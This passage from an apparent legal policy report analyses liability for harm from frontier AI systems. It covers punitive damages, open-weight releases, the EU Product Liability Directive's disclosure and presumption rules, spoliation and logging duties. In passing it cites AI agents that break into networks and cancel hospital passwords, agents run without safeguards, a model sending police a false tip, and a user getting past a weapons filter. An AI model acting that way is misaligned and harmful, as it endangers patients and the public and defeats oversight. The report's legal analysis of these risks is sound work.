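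Real managers may be more cautious than this, because they would lose their jobs and reputations in a bankruptcy. But they might be less cautious if they expected the government to rescue the company.

### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages they could not cover when the same danger causes a smaller accident. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, based on the larger disaster that might have happened. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to other people's rights, but Weil would not require such conduct.

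Take the developer with the basic programme. If the catastrophe happened, the company could pay $5 billion and the remaining $195 billion would go unpaid. At a 1% chance, that shortfall averages $1.95 billion. Suppose the same weakness also has a 50% chance of causing a small accident first. The court would then award $3.9 billion in punitive damages, because half of $3.9 billion is $1.95 billion. If better safety reduced the chance of both accidents equally, the developer's average costs would match society's, and the comprehensive programme would be its cheapest choice. (This ignores the possibility that both accidents happen.)

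The idea is clever, but it works only if small accidents are likely to happen before a large one. If the chance of a small accident were only 10%, the award would have to be $19.5 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. In this example the method fails once that chance falls below about 39%. An agent that might disable hospitals across a country would probably disable a few first, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen may cause no small accident before the large one.

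The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened. In the example, putting that chance at 1% instead of 0.1% would change the award tenfold. Experts' estimates of such risks differ by much more than a factor of ten.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, an award of $3.9 billion would be 390 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring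 people outside the case. A legislature that wanted Weil's result might do better to make developers pay the state a fee for the risk, though it would have to make the same difficult estimate.

### Open-weight models

Strict liability is especially hard on developers of open-weight models, because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. Under section 5 of the ARCH Act, they would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the released model, or a model derived from it, for five years. A third party who removed the safeguards would usually not be a frontier developer, and so would not be liable under the Act.

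Ramakrishnan counts the benefits of open release among the reasons to prefer negligence. Independent researchers can study the model, defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, and a few large companies have less power over the technology. A court applying negligence can weigh these benefits against the danger, whereas the ARCH Act would make the developer pay however large the benefits were.

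The usual reply is that the developer chose to release the weights knowing it could never recall them. Someone has to bear the loss, and the victims had no say in the release. The five-year limit and the foreseeability requirement also make the rule milder than it first appears. Over time, other models will have similar abilities, so the developer can more easily argue that an attacker would have used one of them instead.

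The bill is unclear about how far this protection goes. Its general rule makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, even if the harm was unforeseeable. That rule has no five-year limit and no exemption for open-weight models. Victims of an attack in the sixth year would argue that the general rule still applied, and the developer would answer that this reading makes the five-year limit pointless. The legislature should clarify whether the general rule applies after five years.

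Strict liability could also encourage the releases it punishes most severely, because victims have much more trouble proving which model was involved when it runs outside the developer's servers. Ramakrishnan notes that the temptation to release exists under either standard, but only a negligence court could hold the reckless release itself against the developer.

### Contracts

Contracts could instead allocate some of the risk. The hospitals' contractor knew which servers its agent could reach, and the developer knew more about the model. They could agree on who should pay for an accident and adjust the price accordingly. This has advantages over a fixed rule because an arrangement that suits a hospital may not suit a video game company.

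A contract can divide the losses between the developer and the contractor, but it can't take away the patients' claims, because they never signed it. It may also divide the losses badly. The Future of Life Institute finds that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that have little ability to test or safeguard the model. A small contractor that promised to cover the developer's losses would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid damages for sixty deaths.

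Both of the institute's bills therefore void promises to reimburse a developer for liability under the bills. This is sensible when the promise comes from a contractor with no bargaining power, but it seems too broad when it comes from a bank or cloud company that negotiated a lower price for accepting the risk and could afford to pay. A narrower rule would allow agreements with such companies as long as victims could still collect from the developer.

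### Lawsuits instead of rules

In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the White House's preference for liability over new safety rules to lead to disputes over who pays.

There are good arguments for relying on courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a court can judge each case on its facts, without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and that courts in many states are harder for an industry to influence than a single regulator. Liability can also encourage a company to do more than the rules require, because complying with a regulation usually doesn't prove that the company took reasonable care.

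But a lawsuit can take years, most good claims settle before a court sets out any principle, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to choose one. Ramakrishnan defends negligence at length but reaches a similar conclusion. Liability can discourage developers from investigating their own models' dangers, which society depends on them to discover.

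The administration's position also makes negligence in particular harder to prove, because victims can often show carelessness by pointing to a broken safety rule. Without such rules, the hospital families would have to persuade the jury that a careful developer would have required human approval before its agent cancelled the passwords. The developer's experts would say that no such practice existed.

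## What if the developer holds the evidence?

In the hospital case, the developer and the contractor have the logs, the test results and the safeguard settings, while the families have little more than medical records. American civil procedure handles this fairly well once a suit is under way. If their complaint is plausible, the families can demand relevant documents from the developer and subpoena companies they haven't sued, such as a cloud host. Courts in much of Europe order far less disclosure. The European Union has tried to narrow that gap with a law that also sets out what judges should presume when proof is still missing.

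### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products first sold or used in the EU after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) include AI systems, even those that customers use only over the internet. American courts still disagree about whether AI systems count as products, and the AI LEAD Act would settle the question.

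A model released in November 2026 normally stays under the old law. But if Alder substantially modifies it in a January update, the new law applies to the modified version.

Under the recitals, information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover the content of an e-book. Alder would argue, plausibly, that its model gave the man who released the pathogen only information. The families would answer, also plausibly, that their complaint is about the software, which lacked a filter for weapons requests.

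The rules set no threshold of harm, so one injured person can claim as readily as sixty bereaved families, and member states can't cap a company's total liability. They also drop the €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). But only natural persons can recover, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Property used only for professional purposes is excluded, as is data used professionally at all. Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The hospital families could therefore claim, but the hospitals couldn't recover their lost revenue or the cost of restoring their records. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used these rules after the July break-in.

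### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The order can require the defendant to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that outsiders can understand, so a million lines of raw logs might not be enough. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document or attends a hearing. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants.

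The directive leaves pre-suit disclosure and disclosure by third parties to national law. If the families sue only the developer, Article 9 doesn't entitle them to the contractor's logs.

Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but it lists conditions under which a court must presume some of these.

| What the court finds | What it presumes | Example from the hospital case |
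|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer withholds its safeguard settings |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The agent has no logging function, although the law requires one |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | An agent repairing an update cancels passwords |
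| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Patients die after a lockout from medication records |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model issued the command |

A developer that withholds evidence therefore faces a presumption of defect, but not of causation. The families could try to combine this with a second presumption: if a presumed defect counts as an established one, and deaths are typical after such a lockout, the court would have to presume the causal link too. The text doesn't settle whether they can do this, though the more natural reading seems to be that they can.

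The presumption about typical damage depends mainly on experience of similar cases, as the Vaccine Injury Table does. Nobody has that experience with pathogen attacks planned with a model's help, so those families would need the last presumption in this report's table. That presumption is fairly generous, because a court can accept that causation is excessively difficult to prove without the claimant having to explain how the AI system works or why its workings create that difficulty.

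The word "likely" could also matter a great deal in countries where the ordinary standard of proof approaches ninety percent. The chance that the hospital outage had killed any particular patient was 67%. A family relying on that figure alone would not meet a ninety percent standard, but could reasonably call the outage a likely cause of death.

None of this shows whose model was involved. If the attacker had accounts with Alder, Birch and Cedar and all three have deleted their logs, each developer can argue that there is only a one-in-three chance that its model helped him, which is not "likely" in the ordinary sense.

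### How a developer can answer

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In the hospital case, the developer might produce server records showing that the failed update had corrupted the medication system before the agent did anything. Good logs can therefore help clear a developer as well as help prove it liable, and a developer that has kept none may be unable to rebut the presumptions.

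The developer also has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under the developer's control. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence could be strong for a model that does something nobody has seen before. However, under a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable. The outcome will probably depend on how specifically a court describes the defect, as it does with foreseeability.

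Blaming a criminal is a weaker defense under Article 13 than in an American court. A third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. If a defect in Alder's model also caused the damage, the extortion gang's crimes would not reduce Alder's liability.

### Late national laws

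Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey published less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had draft laws, seven were at an early stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

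Germany had been behind, but its parliament passed the new law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky reports that Austria had still not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December.

A directive binds governments, not companies, until national law gives effect to it. An Austrian victim therefore couldn't invoke Article 9 directly against a developer. Austrian judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive where the wording of that law allowed, and the victim might be able to claim damages from the state for its delay in implementing the directive.

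The national laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier to show "excessive difficulties". The directive doesn't expressly allow that variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

### The AI Liability Directive and calls to replace it

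The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have covered some of the victims the first law leaves out. It dealt with fault-based claims against anyone, for any type of damage or victim. A company in Hugging Face's position could have used it if national law recognised its loss.

The proposal's main presumption covered only part of the causal chain. If a defendant had been careless, and the carelessness had probably influenced what the AI system did, a court would presume that it had. The claimant still had to prove that the system's output caused the damage. If the hospitals' contractor had carelessly switched off an approval check, the court could presume that this led the agent to cancel the passwords, but each family would still have to prove that the cancellation killed its relative. The proposal also excluded claims where an AI system had merely informed somebody's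 decision, according to the think tank cep. That would probably have ruled out the pathogen case.

The European Commission stopped short of reversing the burden of proof because it feared this would discourage innovation. It planned to consider later whether some AI systems needed strict liability and compulsory insurance. Instead, it withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

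The agent break-ins of 2026 revived the argument. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, already provides a full rulebook. But Axel Voss, from the same political group, is among those who see gaps in the law, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast interview (Jahangir, 2026).

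Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act lets officials demand information and impose fines but doesn't compensate victims. Reviving the old proposal unchanged wouldn't solve the problem either, because claimants would still have to prove the last step of causation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development. That would fill a clear gap, because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release.

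### Malfunctions that nobody can explain

American product law has a rule for victims who can't identify the defect. Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer that a defect caused an accident if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and other causes were not solely responsible. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a family blamed a fatal house fire on a refrigerator's wiring, while the defendants blamed a grease fire on the stove. New York's highest court let the claim continue because the family's experts had offered evidence that the fire did not start at the stove.

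The doctrine can apply to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a jury consider whether a fault had made a Toyota Camry accelerate by itself, although the driver's experts couldn't identify the precise bug.

The hospital families could reasonably argue that software for repairing updates doesn't normally cut off ward alarms unless something is wrong with it. But they would need the logs to address other explanations, such as bad instructions from the contractor or an intruder on the network. The doctrine is much less useful to victims who don't know whether the product failed at all than to those who know which product failed but not why.

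Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence. If a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. An agent that hacks a stranger's network would be a clear example.

Courts already let juries infer negligence from some accidents, but usually only from those that seldom happen when people take care. That condition fits AI poorly, because even careful developers' models sometimes misbehave. Ramakrishnan's rule would avoid this problem by basing the inference on what the model did, though the families would still have to prove causation. Juries might then hold developers liable for behaviour that no precaution could have prevented, which is close to strict liability. But a developer could defend itself with its test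 records, and the rule would give it a good reason to keep them.

### Destroyed evidence

If a developer has deleted its logs, the consequences in an American federal court depend mainly on when and why it did so. A company must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it can anticipate a suit. If it fails to, and nobody can replace the evidence, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can go further only if the company meant to keep the records from its opponent. In that case, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it.

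The games company Epic sued Google over its app store. Google employees had used chats that vanished after 24 hours, and in 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case.

An inference like that could supply the missing proof of attribution. If Alder destroyed its logs after the police called, a jury might presume that the logs showed its model correcting the attacker's method. But a developer that routinely deletes every conversation after thirty days has probably done nothing wrong if it didn't yet know of the attack. The attacker's conversations lasted four months, so a developer with that policy could lawfully delete most of them before he released anything.

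California's highest court has gone further when evidence is missing because the defendant broke a safety rule. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could reason similarly about a developer that broke a duty to keep logs. But a legislature would first have to create that duty, and neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to record what their models do.

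### Which records would have to exist?

Courts can order a company to disclose only records that it has or could compile. Six kinds of records would matter most in a case like the hospital outage.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which model acted, and which test results apply to it | Developer or cloud host |
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked for and what the model supplied | Developer or cloud host |
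| Tool actions, with times | Which command did the damage, and what had failed before it | Deployer |
| Safeguard settings | Whether a filter or approval check was switched on | Developer and deployer |
| Test results | What the developer knew, or should have found out, before release | Developer |
| Identity of the deployer | Who gave the agent its task and permissions | Developer's account records |

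These records are most useful together. The developer's log may show that the model wrote a command to cancel passwords, but only the contractor's log can show that the command ran, and when. Safeguard settings are easy to overlook, but two copies of the same version can behave very differently if their settings differ. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran without the usual safeguards, so tests of the ordinary commercial version would have been a poor guide to their behavior.

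Companies would also have to keep the records long enough. A thirty-day limit would have been too short for the Philadelphia police, who didn't learn for 81 days that an AI model had sent them a false tip, and for Anthropic, which took about three months to find its April incident.

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for systems it classifies as high-risk. This could help claimants, because EU recitals treat the lack of a legally required logging function as a reason to presume a defect. But the EU has postponed the dates on which the high-risk rules apply, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records. Until those rules apply, claimants will rarely be able to use missing logs to establish the presumption.

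### Reporting deadlines

Incident reports are a weaker substitute for logs, but they can alert investigators while the logs still exist. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline, from January 2027, is 72 hours. Suppose the hospitals were in both states, the outage qualified as a reportable loss of control, and the developer traced the outage to its model on 1 March, after the danger had passed. The developer would have to report to New York by 4 March but could wait until 16 March to report to California.

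Twelve days can matter if other companies are deleting records on a thirty-day schedule. However, reports filed early to meet New York's deadline will contain more mistakes. Hugging Face's first account needed several corrections within two weeks. Requiring a short first report and later corrections would probably work better than waiting for a complete report.

Neither deadline helps if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. The reports also go to state agencies rather than victims, and California exempts them from its public records law. They could still help a later suit indirectly. A developer that has reported deaths to the state can hardly claim that it didn't expect to be sued, so its duty to preserve evidence would begin by then at the latest.

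The White House also demanded in October 2026 that AI companies report incidents. A single national reporting channel would help when an agent attacks computers in ten states at once. But unless a statute backs such a demand, a company that ignores it faces no fine, and victims gain no right to read the reports other companies submit.

### Safety documentation

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers keep much broader records of how they manage risk. It draws on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Aviation software standards, for example, require documentation that auditors can trace through a program's whole life. The nuclear example is partly a warning, because Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima accident met formal requirements while encouraging people to overlook uncomfortable facts. The paper therefore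 calls for developers to document the trade-offs they made and show that they dealt with problems instead of merely filling in forms.

One argument for voluntary documentation is that careful companies would gain from it, because good records can reduce their liability and make insurance easier to get. Research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry supports this claim. It is plausible for a developer that tested its model well, but a careless developer's records would mainly help the people suing it. Voluntary documentation is therefore likely to be thinnest in the cases where victims most need it.

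Kierans and colleagues suggest certification by a federal body, with a cap on liability to attract developers. The cap would reduce what victims of a large disaster could recover. Requiring developers to keep the records would avoid that loss, though the industry's lobbyists would be more likely to block it.

The proposal also helps claimants prove carelessness more than it helps them prove causation. Records of testing and risk decisions would help the hospital families prove that the developer was careless. But only records of the event itself can show which model cancelled the passwords, or whether the failed update had already done the damage.

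### Privacy, secrets and storage

Storage is probably the smallest cost. Suppose a developer handles two billion requests a day and keeps five kilobytes of text for each. That is 10 terabytes a day, or 3,650 over a year. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $876,000 a year. Agents produce far longer records, but even ten times the volume would cost less than $9 million a year.

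Privacy is a much better objection to a permanent logging law. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and legal trouble, and almost none of them will ever hurt anyone. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order overrode the choices of users who had deleted their chats. The duty to save new conversations ended that September, but a permanent logging law would create the same conflict for every user. It would also create a large archive that thieves and governments could try to obtain.

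A developer could reduce the risk by keeping full text for a short time and a hash of each output for longer. A hash here is a short string calculated from the output with a secret key. A hospital that found a suspicious command on its servers could send it to several developers, and each could calculate the hash and look for a match without having kept the conversations. A match could help identify which model produced the command, but the method fails if anyone has changed a single character. It also can't show whether an attacker needed the model's advice, because the text of that advice has been deleted.

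Courts have long protected trade secrets with sealed documents and restricted hearings. Disclosure is harder to manage when the records are dangerous, as the most relevant ones may be. A log of how a man got past a weapons filter is evidence for his victims' families, but it could also show another attacker how to do the same. Article 9 lets European judges consider third parties' interests when they decide what to disclose, which should allow them to let only a few experts see such a log.

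### Models on private computers

None of these tools produces logs from an open-weight model that somebody has downloaded and runs on their own computer. The developer never receives the prompts, so it would have nothing to hand over under a disclosure order, and it can't be punished for failing to preserve records it never had. It may not hear of an incident in time to report it. A law could require the software that runs such models to keep logs, but users could switch logging off, and someone planning a mass killing would have a strong reason to do so.

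The directive may not apply to the developer, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract customers might still be acting commercially, since the directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. Either way, companies that build such a model into their own commercial products are liable for its defects. This liability helps those companies' customers, but not people harmed by someone who runs the model on his own computer.

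The developer could still have to disclose the tests it ran before release, and the families might learn from them how dangerous the published model was. But unless investigators could recover the model from the attacker's computer and identify it, the families might never be able to show that he had used it.
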